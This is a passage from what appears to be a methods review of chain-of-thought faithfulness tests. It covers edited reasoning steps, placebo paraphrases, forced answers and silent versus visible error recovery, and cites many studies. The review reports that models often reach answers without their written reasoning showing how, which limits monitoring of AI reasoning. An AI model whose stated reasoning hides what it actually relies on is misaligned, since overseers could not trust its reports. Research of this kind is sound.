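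Answers changed most often under factored decomposition. In one case the model had to decide whether spiders can help aubergine farmers control parasites. When the answer to a subquestion was edited to say that spiders don't eat pests, the model's final answer changed from yes to no. Radhakrishnan and colleagues say that over two-thirds of the inserted errors should almost certainly have changed the answer. The percentages also include the remaining errors, which may not have affected the answer, so they probably understate how often the model followed an error that mattered.

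But the two tests give different results for subquestions in one text. Truncation, which involves no rewriting, changed about as many answers as it did with an ordinary chain, while inserted errors changed three times as many as they did with an ordinary chain. The model may have relied more on explicit answers to subquestions. It may also have repaired errors less often when it had to continue in a question-and-answer format. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because an error could affect the final answer only if it survived the rewriting.

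Some studies compare leaving the rest of the reasoning unchanged after an edit with having the model rewrite it. For example, *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026) removes an error from a translation model's reasoning in one condition, and in another also has the model rewrite the rest. Comparing the two conditions shows how much of the effect comes from removing the error and how much from the new text.

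### Swapping and deleting steps

For a swap, the researcher needs a second chain, and a good way to get one is to ask the same question with different numbers. If 9 eggs break instead of 5, a model might write "9 break, so 27 are left", and the researcher can put that sentence into the original chain. The sentence is correct arithmetic in a model's own wording, so it has fewer obvious signs of tampering than a number typed in by hand. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored the chain, or it may have noticed the mismatch with the 5 broken eggs in the question.

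A step from an unrelated question, such as one about the speed of a train, is less useful. It does not imply any particular answer to the question about eggs, and a model can ignore it and lose only the original step. The researcher can also sample a replacement from the model under test, as *Thought Branches* (2025) does.

Deleting a step requires only the original chain, but the effects are easy to miss. If "5 break, so 31 are left" is deleted from the egg chain, the next sentence still contains 31, so the model loses the explanation but keeps the result. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports negative results for interventions on single steps, including deletion. It attributes them to redundancy, since a model can recover the correct answer from other steps even when an important one is missing. An unchanged answer after a deletion is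 therefore weak evidence that the step had no role.

There are two ways around this. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) looks for effects on later steps in the reasoning. It deletes one step, has the model regenerate a later one, and uses a language model to judge whether the meaning has changed. The model always picks its most likely next token, so random variation can't account for a difference. The test can show that one step depends on another even when the final answer stays the same. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) instead reduces the redundancy. It adds small random amounts to the numbers in a step, then repeats the test with all the preceding steps altered too, so the model has fewer places to find the original values.

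### Placebo edits

In the egg chain, the placebo "thirty-six" changes the same word as the material edit. For longer passages, a language model can write the placebo. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), which compares seven interventions, has a model reword the chain while keeping all the information and the order of the steps. The reworded chain stops before the final answer.

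The placebo should also change about as much text as the edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured the share of tokens that an edit changed and had a model write a paraphrase that changed a similar share, usually within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts failed to produce a match, they used the closest paraphrase that changed no more than the edit did. This rule can leave the placebo slightly too small, which would make net sensitivity look higher than it is.

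When Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9% of them. A placebo edit, which paraphrased one sentence, changed 14.1% of the answers. The difference of 0.8 points was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without the placebo, the 14.9% could have been mistaken for evidence that the model treats men and women differently. These were edits to questions, and the placebo rate for edits to a chain of thought may be quite different.

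The placebo must also go through the same steps as the material edit. If a model regenerates the chain after the error, it should do the same after the placebo, so that random differences in the new text affect both. For a deletion, a suitable placebo is to remove a sentence of similar length that only repeats what the chain has already established.

Lanham and colleagues used paraphrases for a different purpose, to test whether the exact wording of a chain carried hidden information that helped the model. They had a model reword the beginning of each chain without seeing the question, so that it couldn't steer the text towards the right answer. The original model then wrote the rest. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every question set, which suggests that the exact wording wasn't responsible for the chain's benefit. This result doesn't provide a placebo rate, however, because accuracy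 can stay level while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

Their other control replaced the whole chain with dots, to test whether a model benefits just from processing more tokens before it answers. The dots didn't improve accuracy on any set and slightly reduced it on some. Filler does help some newer models. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic and code questions in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* and found that meaningless filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) also reports gains in open-weight models. On one addition task, 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%.

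Filler can also lower accuracy. Baherwani and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of a set of multiplication problems without filler but almost none after lists of animals or fruits, because it produced long outputs instead of short answers. Adding filler is therefore a poor substitute for simply removing the chain. A researcher who replaces a chain with dots and sees no change in the answer can't tell whether the model didn't need the chain or used the extra tokens to work out the answer again. The question-only baseline should contain no filler, and results with filler should be reported separately.

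### Checking an edit

The researcher should check the following before giving an edited chain to either model:

- The edit's position is on record, and the set includes early and late edits. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, found that GPT-4 returned to the correct answer most often when the altered number had already appeared correctly in the question or the chain. It did so least often when the text repeated the error.
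- The error is small enough to be believable. In the same study, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 all recovered more often when a number was too high by 101 than when it was too high by 1. Ten random wrong characters earlier in the text also made recovery more likely, so an edit shouldn't introduce typing mistakes.
- The edited text really leads to another answer. Yee and colleagues checked this by hand for every error. In a multiple-choice test the new result should match one of the other options exactly, which would have avoided the problem with the televisions.
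- Each material edit has a placebo in the same position, of about the same size and with the same treatment of the sentences that follow.
- The right answer does not survive elsewhere in the text. In the egg chain this means looking for 31 as well as $62, since 31 gives most of the answer away. A simple search for digits isn't enough. The program that Yee and colleagues used did not recognise numbers written as words, such as "half", or match 0.7 with 70%.

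## Showing the edited text and collecting an answer

Two researchers could give the same edited reasoning to the same model and record different answers because they collect the answer differently. Suppose the text is "3 boxes of 12 eggs make 46. 5 break, so 41 are left. 41 eggs at $2 each bring in". One researcher asks for the final answer immediately, and the model answers $82. The other lets the model keep writing, and it corrects the 46 to 36 and answers $62.

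The result can also depend on whether the chain still contains a final answer and whether the text appears in the model's own turn or in a user message. If the setup for the writer and the reader differs in any of these respects, the writer-reader gap will include the effect of that difference.

### Answering at once or reasoning further

To get a *forced answer*, the researcher closes the reasoning and adds a cue such as "the final answer is", so the model has to answer from the supplied text. With *continued reasoning*, the researcher leaves the reasoning open, and the model can add more steps before it answers.

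Cheng and colleagues compared the two methods on intact chains from three writers, which they gave to four weaker readers. They split each chain into ten segments of similar length and supplied the first segment, then added one at a time until the reader had the full chain. At each length, each reader answered five times, and the researchers used the most common answer. They also recorded where the complete correct answer first appeared in the chain, which they call *answer leakage*. The table gives the share of readers' first correct answers that came before that point.

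| Question set | Form of the answer | Forced answer | Continued reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | A whole number from 0 to 999 | 5.5% | 88.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice in many subjects) | One of up to ten options | 64.4% | – |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | A full grid of who lives where and owns what | 40.1% | 77.1% |

On AIME, then, 94.5% of the first correct forced answers came only once the answer was in the text. With Qwen3-4B as the writer, the four readers also improved almost in step, although their unaided abilities differed a good deal. This suggests that the supplied text, more than the reader's skill, limited what a forced reader could do. (The leakage check on AIME searched for the correct number anywhere in the chain. A number that turned up earlier by coincidence would count as leakage, so 94.5% may be somewhat too high.)

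When the same readers could continue, they usually reached the answer before it appeared in the chain. This was partly due to their own ability, since they solved between 16% and 46% of the AIME problems without help. But the chains also helped. Cheng and colleagues examined 494 cases in which a reader failed without the chain but succeeded with a part of it that did not yet contain the answer. The text mainly supplied an approach to the problem in 235 cases and part of the calculation in 234. The rest were unclear. A language model sorted the cases, and the researchers agreed with it in 42 of the 50 they checked.

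MMLU-Pro depends more on knowledge. The readers' forced answers differed in accuracy before the readers saw any of the chain, and their accuracy ranking stayed roughly the same until the chain was nearly complete. A correct forced answer on these questions may therefore come from what the reader already knew. It may also be a lucky guess, which is far more likely with ten options than with a thousand possible numbers.

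ZebraLogic answers have many parts, so a chain that contains only some of them can still help a reader. When readers first gave a correct forced answer, an average of 82.8% of the parts had already appeared in the chain. When readers could continue the reasoning, an average of only 37.7% had appeared by their first correct answer, and they worked out the rest.

These experiments used no edits, and every reader was weaker than its writer, so the percentages don't estimate how often an edit would change an answer, but they do show what can go wrong with each method. For example, a researcher who inserts an error early in an AIME chain, cuts the text there and forces an answer may find no effect because neither model can finish the problem from that point. The researcher could detect this by cutting the original chain at the same place, since it would not lead to the right answer either.

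Letting the models continue reasoning avoids that problem, but they can then correct the error, so an answer of $62 doesn't show whether a model ever used the 46.

### Checking that the answer was really forced

Reasoning models use a special marker to separate their reasoning from their reply. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses this marker to force an answer partway through the reasoning. It cuts the reasoning off after a chosen sentence, adds the marker and then a phrase that introduces the answer, and has the model continue with its most likely token at each step.

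Inserting the end-of-reasoning marker does not always stop a model from reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted it partway through the chains of four models, using two methods designed to save computation by stopping the reasoning early. Depending on the method, QwQ-32B went on reasoning in what should have been its reply, and later produced a second end marker, in 23% to 34% of its outputs. The rate was 16% to 28% for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and below 3% for Qwen3-14B.

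The extra text was often long. When the DeepSeek model resumed its reasoning on AIME problems, one of the two methods left a median of 4,674 tokens before the second marker. The rate also rose as the early stop removed more of the reasoning. On one set of mathematics problems, it reached about 40% when more than nine-tenths of the chain was missing and was zero when the model had ended its reasoning on its own.

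In a writer-reader test, resumed reasoning could produce a gap between the two models that has nothing to do with reliance on the chain. If QwQ-32B is the writer and Qwen3-14B the reader, the writer has many more opportunities to correct an error after its reasoning has supposedly ended, so it would look less sensitive to the edit. Starting the answer for the model and allowing only enough tokens to complete it reduces these opportunities. The researcher should still count the outputs that resume reasoning and report the count for each model, because dropping them without comment would skew the sample toward questions that are easier for that model to answer immediately.

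The phrase that introduces the answer also matters. Cheng and colleagues used a plain one, "Based on the reasoning so far, the final answer is". *SABER* (2026), a method for deciding when a model can stop reasoning, includes a cue that tells the model its previous reasoning was incorrect and asks for a corrected answer. That cue is useful for testing how easily a model changes its answer, but in an editing test it would make the model more likely to discard the edited text. Both models should therefore get the same neutral cue.

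### When the chain still contains an answer

When a chain ends with a line like "The answer is 62", a model can copy the answer from it. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested how much this distorts experiments that damage different parts of a chain to find out which steps matter. Garcia used GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems whose worked solutions usually end with such a line. He changed numbers and operations in the first, middle or last third of each solution, then had Qwen 2.5-3B answer the question using the corrupted solution.

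With an intact solution, the model was right 97% of the time. Corrupting the first or middle third made no real difference, but corrupting the last third reduced accuracy to 21%. Most of this drop depended on the answer line. When Garcia removed only that line and repeated the test, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by just 4 points, from 96% to 92%, while corrupting the middle third caused the largest loss, 6 points. Without the second test, a researcher might conclude that the model relied mainly on the final steps of the calculation.

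The 4-point figure comes from 300 questions, but the accuracies behind the 76-point figure come from a set of 100, although Garcia describes the comparison as matched on 300. The gap between the two figures is too large for this mismatch to explain. A bigger concern is that these solutions are short, so the last third may contain little for the corruption to change once the answer line is removed. The 4 points could then understate how much the final calculation matters.

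In another experiment, Garcia kept every step of the solution correct and changed only the last line to a wrong answer, so the reasoning and the answer line conflicted.

| Model | Accuracy with a correct last line | Accuracy with a wrong last line | Followed the wrong line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 99% | 2% | 98% |
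| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 96% | 94% | 1% |

The small models mostly repeated the wrong answer in the last line, even though the steps above it led to the right one. When Garcia corrupted the steps but left a correct last line, Qwen 2.5-3B still answered correctly 95% of the time and Qwen3-8B 99%. The result didn't depend on the chain coming from elsewhere, since Qwen 2.5-3B also followed a wrong last line on its own chains 69% of the time.

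Larger models tend to follow the wrong last line less often, though the decline is less smooth than the table suggests. The 100% for Qwen 2.5-7B comes from a version of the test with a more forceful last line. With the ordinary wording, Qwen 2.5 followed the wrong line 59% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. Other 14-billion-parameter models followed it much more often than Qwen 2.5-14B did, so size alone doesn't determine the rate. Qwen3-8B's results are hard to reconcile with Garcia's account. Its accuracy stayed at 100% when any third of the standard solutions was corrupted, yet it followed a wrong last line 73% of the time.

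Garcia recommends three controls for this kind of experiment:

- Compare accuracy with the chain against the question-only baseline, to establish that the chain makes a difference.
- Record where the final answer appears in the chains.
- Corrupt early, middle and late steps separately, and report all three results.

The study also repeats the corruption with the answer line removed, which is the most direct check. Ending the text early is better than replacing the answer with a filler sentence. When Garcia used "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." as filler, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the right number with the wrong sign on 94 of 100 questions.

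Garcia's models are all open and fairly small, and none is close to the current frontier, but other work supports parts of the finding. On AIME, readers forced to answer seldom succeeded until the answer was in the text, which fits the idea that a model asked to answer at once looks for a stated result. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, on multiple-choice questions that it otherwise almost never got wrong. A short note naming a wrong option produced errors 21.7% of the time when it came just before the model answered, and 10.9% when it came in the instructions at the start.

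This supports Garcia's point that a bare answer has the most influence near the end, and does so at a model size where Garcia's own Qwen model had become almost immune. But Ni's notes were attributed to an organiser or participant and were not part of a reasoning chain. The pattern also reversed when the note included a persuasive false argument. Such a note caused errors 67.2% of the time when it came before the question and 40.4% when it came after the options.

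The writer-reader test can mislead if one model copies answers more readily than the other. Suppose the researcher changes 36 to 46 but leaves the old "$62" at the end. A small reader may repeat the $62 and appear to ignore the error, while a larger writer that works through the steps reaches $82. If the researcher instead changes only the last line to $82, a small reader that copies it will appear sensitive to the whole chain, although it used only that number. Removing the answer from the text prevents both mistakes.

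### Whose turn holds the text

Chat models receive a conversation with labels that separate the user's messages from the model's own replies. The same error can have very different effects in the two places. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured this with 14 open models that had not been trained to reason at length before answering. In one condition the error was in the model's own turn, and the model continued from there. In the other, the user's message contained the same error and the model wrote a new reply. Tsui then compared how often the model reached the correct answer:

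**Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)**

A blind spot of 0 means the model recovers equally often in both conditions, and 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own turn but sometimes does when the user presents the error. The blind spot averaged 64.5% over the models and question sets. Appending "Wait" to the error in the model's own turn reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The accuracies behind these figures, averaged over the models, are as follows.

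| Where the error appears | Very simple questions | GSM8K problems with an inserted error | Harder mathematics with errors that models had made |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| The model's own turn, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

The models clearly had the ability to correct most of these errors, since they did so when a single word was added. Tsui attributes the problem to training data, where ordinary examples of good answers rarely show a mistake followed by a correction. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

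However, the comparison changes the text's position in the conversation as well as its apparent author. On the simple questions, the inserted text was a complete reply, such as "The answer is 3" to the question 1 + 1. A model can stop after that text if it appears in the model's own turn, but a user's message calls for a new reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the label from that of the position. This hardly matters for a writer-reader test, because moving a chain from a prefill to a user's message changes both.

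To see how large the distortion could be, suppose one model acts as both writer and reader. The researcher prefills the text when the model is the writer and puts it in the user's message when it is the reader. At the average rates for GSM8K, the model would give a wrong answer 82% of the time as the writer and 12% as the reader. If placebo edits changed no answers, the writer-reader gap would be about −70 points, even though the writer and reader are the same model. With two different models, the same bias could hide a real positive gap.

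Tsui found that reasoning models had much smaller blind spots, some of them negative. On the GSM8K problems, Llama-3.3-70B had a blind spot of 69%, while a version that DeepSeek had trained on long chains of reasoning had one of −3%. A difference in placement may therefore have little effect on a test that uses only reasoning models, but it could greatly distort one that pairs a reasoning model with an ordinary model.

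The size of the effect also depends on whether the researcher counts how often the model names the error or how often its final answer is right. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, inserted a false statement such as "5 × 16 = 96" into a model's reasoning. They then presented the same statement, word for word, as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory, and asked the model to check its work. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these changes of source made the model significantly more likely to name the error, by 23 to 93 percentage points. They also scored the final answers of two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, and found no significant change in accuracy. Both models had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake. Each comparison used only 30 tasks, so it could have missed a moderate change in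 accuracy.

In those comparisons, the original error stayed in the model's reasoning under every label, which may be why the answers changed so little. Another test by Chen and colleagues is closer to the writer-reader design. On problems that Qwen2.5-72B had originally solved, they inserted a wrong result either into the model's reasoning or under an outside label. The model gave that result as its final answer about 83% of the time when it was in the reasoning and at most 3.3% of the time when it was under an outside label.

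In one of Ni's experiments, the label made almost no difference. Ni showed Qwen3.5-27B a correct worked solution that the model had written earlier, then a misleading note. The solution reduced the influence of a short note by 22.3 points when presented as the model's previous turn and by 22.2 points when presented as another participant's work. When the note also included a false argument, the reductions were 16.3 and 15.8 points. The data can't rule out a difference of about five points, and the experiment tested whether the model would keep a correct solution, not whether it would recover from an error. Still, the result suggests that models don't always treat their own text differently.

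If the chain goes into the user's message, the sentence that introduces it needs careful wording. Ni found that attributing a note to a professor or an organiser rather than another participant raised the error rate by about 10 points for a short note and about 25 for one with an argument. Confident wording raised it by 16 and 27 points respectively, compared with hesitant wording. A test that introduces the chain with "Here is an expert's solution" is therefore different from one that uses "Here is a possible solution".

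### A recommended default

If the aim is to learn whether the writer's answer depends on its chain, the best starting point is to treat both models alike:

1. Place the same edited text in each model's own turn as a prefill, using the part of the turn that the model's chat format reserves for reasoning.
2. Make the later steps agree with the edit, and stop the text just before the final result.
3. Close the reasoning, add the same neutral cue for both models and allow only enough tokens for an answer.
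4. Use the same procedure for the original chain and the placebo, and report how often each model resumed its reasoning.

This arrangement tests whether a model uses the last values in the chain, but it reveals little about the steps that led to them. In the egg chain, for example, a model can answer $82 from the 41 and the $2 alone. To test an earlier step, the researcher can stop the text sooner, provided that both models still reach the right answer when the original chain stops at the same point.

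Letting the model continue reasoning is a useful separate test on the same chains. If an edit changes the forced answer but not the answer after further reasoning, the model can use the edited value and can also recover from the edit. Averaging the two results would hide this. Other changes to the default can also be useful, but each changes what the test measures.

| Change to the default | What the test measures instead |
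|---|---|
| Both models continue reasoning | The combined effect of following the error and recovering from it |
| The text stops soon after the edit | Use of the edited step together with the ability to finish the problem without writing |
| The text includes a final answer | Mostly the tendency to copy a stated answer |
| Both models get the text in the user's message | How each model treats reasoning that someone else presents, even if it wrote that reasoning |
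| Only the reader gets the text in the user's message | The difference between the models mixed with the effect of placement |
| The text ends with "Wait" or a cue that questions the reasoning | The ability to correct the error when something prompts a second look |

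## How models respond to errors in their own reasoning

If the model that wrote the reasoning continues after an edit, its next sentences may show how it handled the error. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu sort these continuations into three outcomes. In one example, they edit the step "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8" by changing the 3 to 7 and the total to 12.

| Outcome | How the model continues | Answer |
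|---|---|---|
| Silent bypass | "So she has 8 apples total." | 8 |
| Self-correction | "Wait, the problem says she buys 3, not 7." | 8 |
| Error propagation | "She now has 12 apples." | 12 |

Net sensitivity does not distinguish silent bypass from self-correction, because both leave the answer unchanged. A model that openly corrects the error must have read the edited step, but one that does not mention the error may have either ignored the step or noticed the error and used the right number.

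A model can also correct an error only partly. In an example from Yee and colleagues, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The edit changed Samantha's amount from $125 to $123. GPT-4 used the wrong figure to calculate Daisy's amount, getting $173, but used the correct $125 for Samantha when it added up all three amounts. Its total was $398, while the correct answer was $400 and the edit implied $396. A scheme that labels every wrong answer as error propagation would miss this partial correction.

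### Telling silent bypass from self-correction

Jia and Mu used a language model, Claude Haiku, to sort the continuations that their simple rules could not classify. They then had a judge relabel all 15,336 continuations with a correct answer under four versions of the instructions. The share labelled as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the version.

One borderline case shows why. The edited step claimed that "not(True) evaluates to True", and the model went on to use the correct value, False, without mentioning the claim. The standard instructions count this as self-correction because the model used the right value, while a stricter version counts it as silent bypass. (The edit was also a poor one. The whole expression was "not(True) and False", which is false with either value, so the answer could not have shown whether the model followed the error.)

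Two people then labelled 500 continuations without seeing the existing labels. They agreed with each other 97.4% of the time, and always agreed on whether the error had propagated. But they labelled 86 of the 119 continuations with a published label of self-correction as silent bypass. That proportion doesn't apply to the full data, because the sample deliberately included many disputed cases, but it suggests that the published self-correction rates are too high.

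Yee and colleagues studied open and silent recovery in 2024, using only human labellers. The table shows their results on GSM8K when a number in the reasoning chain was too high by 1 or by 101.

| Model | Error | All recoveries | Visible in the text | Not visible in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1 | 79.0% | 50.7% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 97.8% | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 67.7% | 2.7% | 65.0% |
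| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 89.7% | 1.8% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | +1 | 31.7% | 2.6% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | +101 | 79.3% | 7.0% | 72.3% |

When GPT-4 recovered from an error, its written reasoning usually showed some trace of the correction (visible recovery). The other two models usually recovered without leaving a trace (invisible recovery). The larger error increased visible recovery and reduced invisible recovery in GPT-4, while in Claude it mainly increased invisible recovery. Yee and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of recovery have distinct mechanisms. The GPT-4 result is weaker support for this than it seems, because when a model recovers from almost every error, one kind of recovery can increase only if the other decreases.

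Their visible category is also broader than Jia and Mu's self-correction, because it includes cases where the model states the right value or redoes the calculation without saying that anything was wrong. The two studies' rates are therefore not comparable.

A model can give the correct answer even when its reasoning ends on a wrong one. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write an arithmetic error for each question and placed it at the start of the model's reasoning. In one case, where the error was 3 + 4 = 6, the model's reasoning concluded that the answer was $20, but its reply gave the correct $18. Three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models recovered in this way on 55% to 78% of GSM8K questions and corrected the error during their reasoning on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected 42.7% of the errors during its reasoning and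 another 20.1% only in its reply.

The models might have solved the problem again in the reply. To check this, Phan and colleagues hid the question and left only the corrupted reasoning. Some replies were still correct, so in those cases the model must have drawn on the reasoning text, even though it rejected its conclusion.

The models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. R1-8B reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning on 17.5% of unedited GSM8K questions, and its reply was right in about one in nine of those cases. The comparison with inserted errors isn't entirely fair, because a model's own mistakes tend to occur on questions it finds hard, while the researchers inserted errors into the reasoning for easy and hard questions alike. Still, a high recovery rate after an edit doesn't mean that a model will catch its own errors equally often.

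Phan and colleagues also looked for signs of error detection inside the models. They measured how a model's internal activity differed between replies that recovered from an error and ordinary correct replies. Adding that difference to the activity during new runs raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K questions with inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. This suggests that at least some silent recoveries involve detecting the error. Jia and Mu had less success with a similar method on Gemma-2-9B. Adding a single direction never turned a silent bypass into an error in 726 attempts, and their strongest intervention changed the outcome in only 14 of 57 cases of error propagation.

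### How often the error reaches the answer

Jia and Mu started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the reasoning, cut off everything after it and had the model continue. In GSM8K they changed a number or an operator. In MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they used five kinds of misleading text, such as a confident claim that a wrong option is correct. They obtained 21,238 usable continuations from Gemma-2-9B and repeated the experiment on two other models.

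| Model | Question set | Accuracy before edits | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 55.3% | 79.7% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 40.8% | 7.5% | 29.8% | 62.8% |
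| Llama-3.1-8B | BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1% | 17.7% | 16.7% | 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 38.5% | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MMLU | 52.4% | 51.3% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2% | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, errors propagated more often on the question sets that were harder for the model. On all three sets, Llama was less accurate than Gemma and propagated more errors.

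Gemma's 40.9% propagation rate on BIG-Bench Hard is probably an overestimate. The two annotators checked 35 continuations that the scoring rule had counted as error propagation and found that 14 had the right answer. In most of these 14, the program had mistaken a stray letter "A" for the answer. In a random sample, the annotators' corrections reduced the propagation rate from 11 in 25 to 6 in 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, and from 5 in 27 to 4 in 27 on MMLU. The rate is still higher on BIG-Bench Hard, but the gap is smaller.

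The best evidence that difficulty plays a role comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, which all have the same four-option format and received the same kinds of edit. Errors propagated in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology, where Gemma's accuracy was 93%, and in 52.2% of cases in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%.

GSM8K is harder to compare with the other sets because both the difficulty and the kind of edit differ. Jia and Mu therefore tested the missing combinations by adding misleading text to GSM8K and changing numbers in multistep arithmetic, one of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

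| Edit | Error propagation on GSM8K | Error propagation on multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

With either kind of edit, errors propagated more often on the harder task. In a regression over 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of edit for 0.8%. These figures overstate the role of difficulty, because changing a number had a far larger effect than adding misleading text on multistep arithmetic. The hardest level in the regression also contained only numerical edits, so the regression couldn't separate the effects of difficulty and kind of edit at that level. The kind of edit seems to matter most when the edit changes something the model needs for its next calculation.

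The numerical result also held for Llama, where errors propagated about 12% of the time on GSM8K and 78% on multistep arithmetic. But the text edits on GSM8K failed for Llama because the edited text contained an answer, which the model treated as final in 97.7% of cases, writing nothing more. Jia and Mu left this condition out of their main figures.

### Models trained to reason at length

The DeepSeek distilled model carried far fewer errors through, even though its accuracy before the edits was lower than Gemma's on every set. Jia and Mu attribute this to training that encourages a model to check its work. But they edited the numbered steps that the model wrote after its main reasoning, so if that reasoning was still in the context, the model could have taken the right answer from there. The results cover only 1,603 continuations, from answers with at least four numbered steps.

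A larger study avoids that problem by editing the main reasoning itself. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata took 600 competition mathematics problems that nine reasoning models had all solved. They edited each model's own chain of thought at five positions, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and removed everything after the edit. The model then continued from each edited chain eight times, and they counted a recovery if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

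Most models recovered from the errors almost every time. The weakest was a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, and edits near the start of the reasoning were the hardest to recover from. Results on science and logic questions were similar. On the logic questions, the researchers also inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five, while the smallest model's fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

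These high rates are compatible with Gemma's and Llama's errors on harder tasks. A problem that a 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve is unlikely to be near the limit of a 32-billion-parameter one, so selecting such problems makes recovery more likely. The models could also reason at length after the edit. The study therefore shows that reasoning models can repair errors on problems well within their ability, but not how they would respond to errors on problems they can barely solve.

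Model size also affects how much errors reduce accuracy outside this group of models. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the opening steps of GSM8K solutions with a wrong calculation inserted. Small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy, while large ones lost much less. The solutions came from the dataset rather than the models, so these figures don't measure how a model responds to errors in its own reasoning.

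Recovery made the reasoning longer, based on the published lengths for the nine models. The table gives the median model's change in length relative to its original chain, excluding the inserted text.

| Edit | Median change in length |
|---|---|
| Correct next step written by another model | +6% |
| Paraphrase of the chain so far | −37% |
| Random characters in the last step | +18% |
| Unrelated Wikipedia text | +158% |
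| Wrong next step | +16% |
| False mathematical fact | +20% |
| Start of an unrelated chain | +35% |

Models added less reasoning after an inserted wrong step than after an inserted paragraph from Wikipedia. One model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote chains about five times as long after a wrong step, but its chains were about as long after a correct step from another model. Most of this model's extra length must therefore come from something other than the error, such as having to resume from an altered chain.

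### When a paraphrase is not a harmless placebo

Paraphrasing kept the meaning of the chain but produced the most consistent drop in accuracy on the mathematics problems. Von Recum and colleagues link this drop to fewer expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right". They used a language model to identify sentences suggesting that something earlier was wrong or irrelevant. These made up 15.3% of sentences in unedited chains. Most edits raised this share for about five sentences. In the paraphrases it was only 6.8%, and the models continued in the same confident style, at 7.6%.

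To test whether the loss of doubt caused the drop in accuracy, the researchers tried to restore doubt on the logic questions by adding "Wait" after each edit. This raised the recovery rate after a paraphrase by 0.2 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on the position. The gain was less than a point after a wrong step and up to 20.5 points after the start of an unrelated chain of reasoning. Most models already recovered almost every time, which left little room for improvement, but the small gains do not establish that the loss of doubt was the main cause of the drop.

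Two other differences could explain part of the drop. GPT-5.1 judged that 7 of 100 sampled mathematics paraphrases were not equivalent to the original, so some may have lost information. The paraphrase also rewrote the whole chain up to the chosen position, whereas the other edits affected only one step.

Using these paraphrases as placebos could produce a negative net sensitivity, because the placebo would change more answers than the error did. The model would then appear not to rely on its reasoning, when it was in fact sensitive to how the reasoning was written. A placebo should therefore match the edit in size and keep phrases like "let me check".

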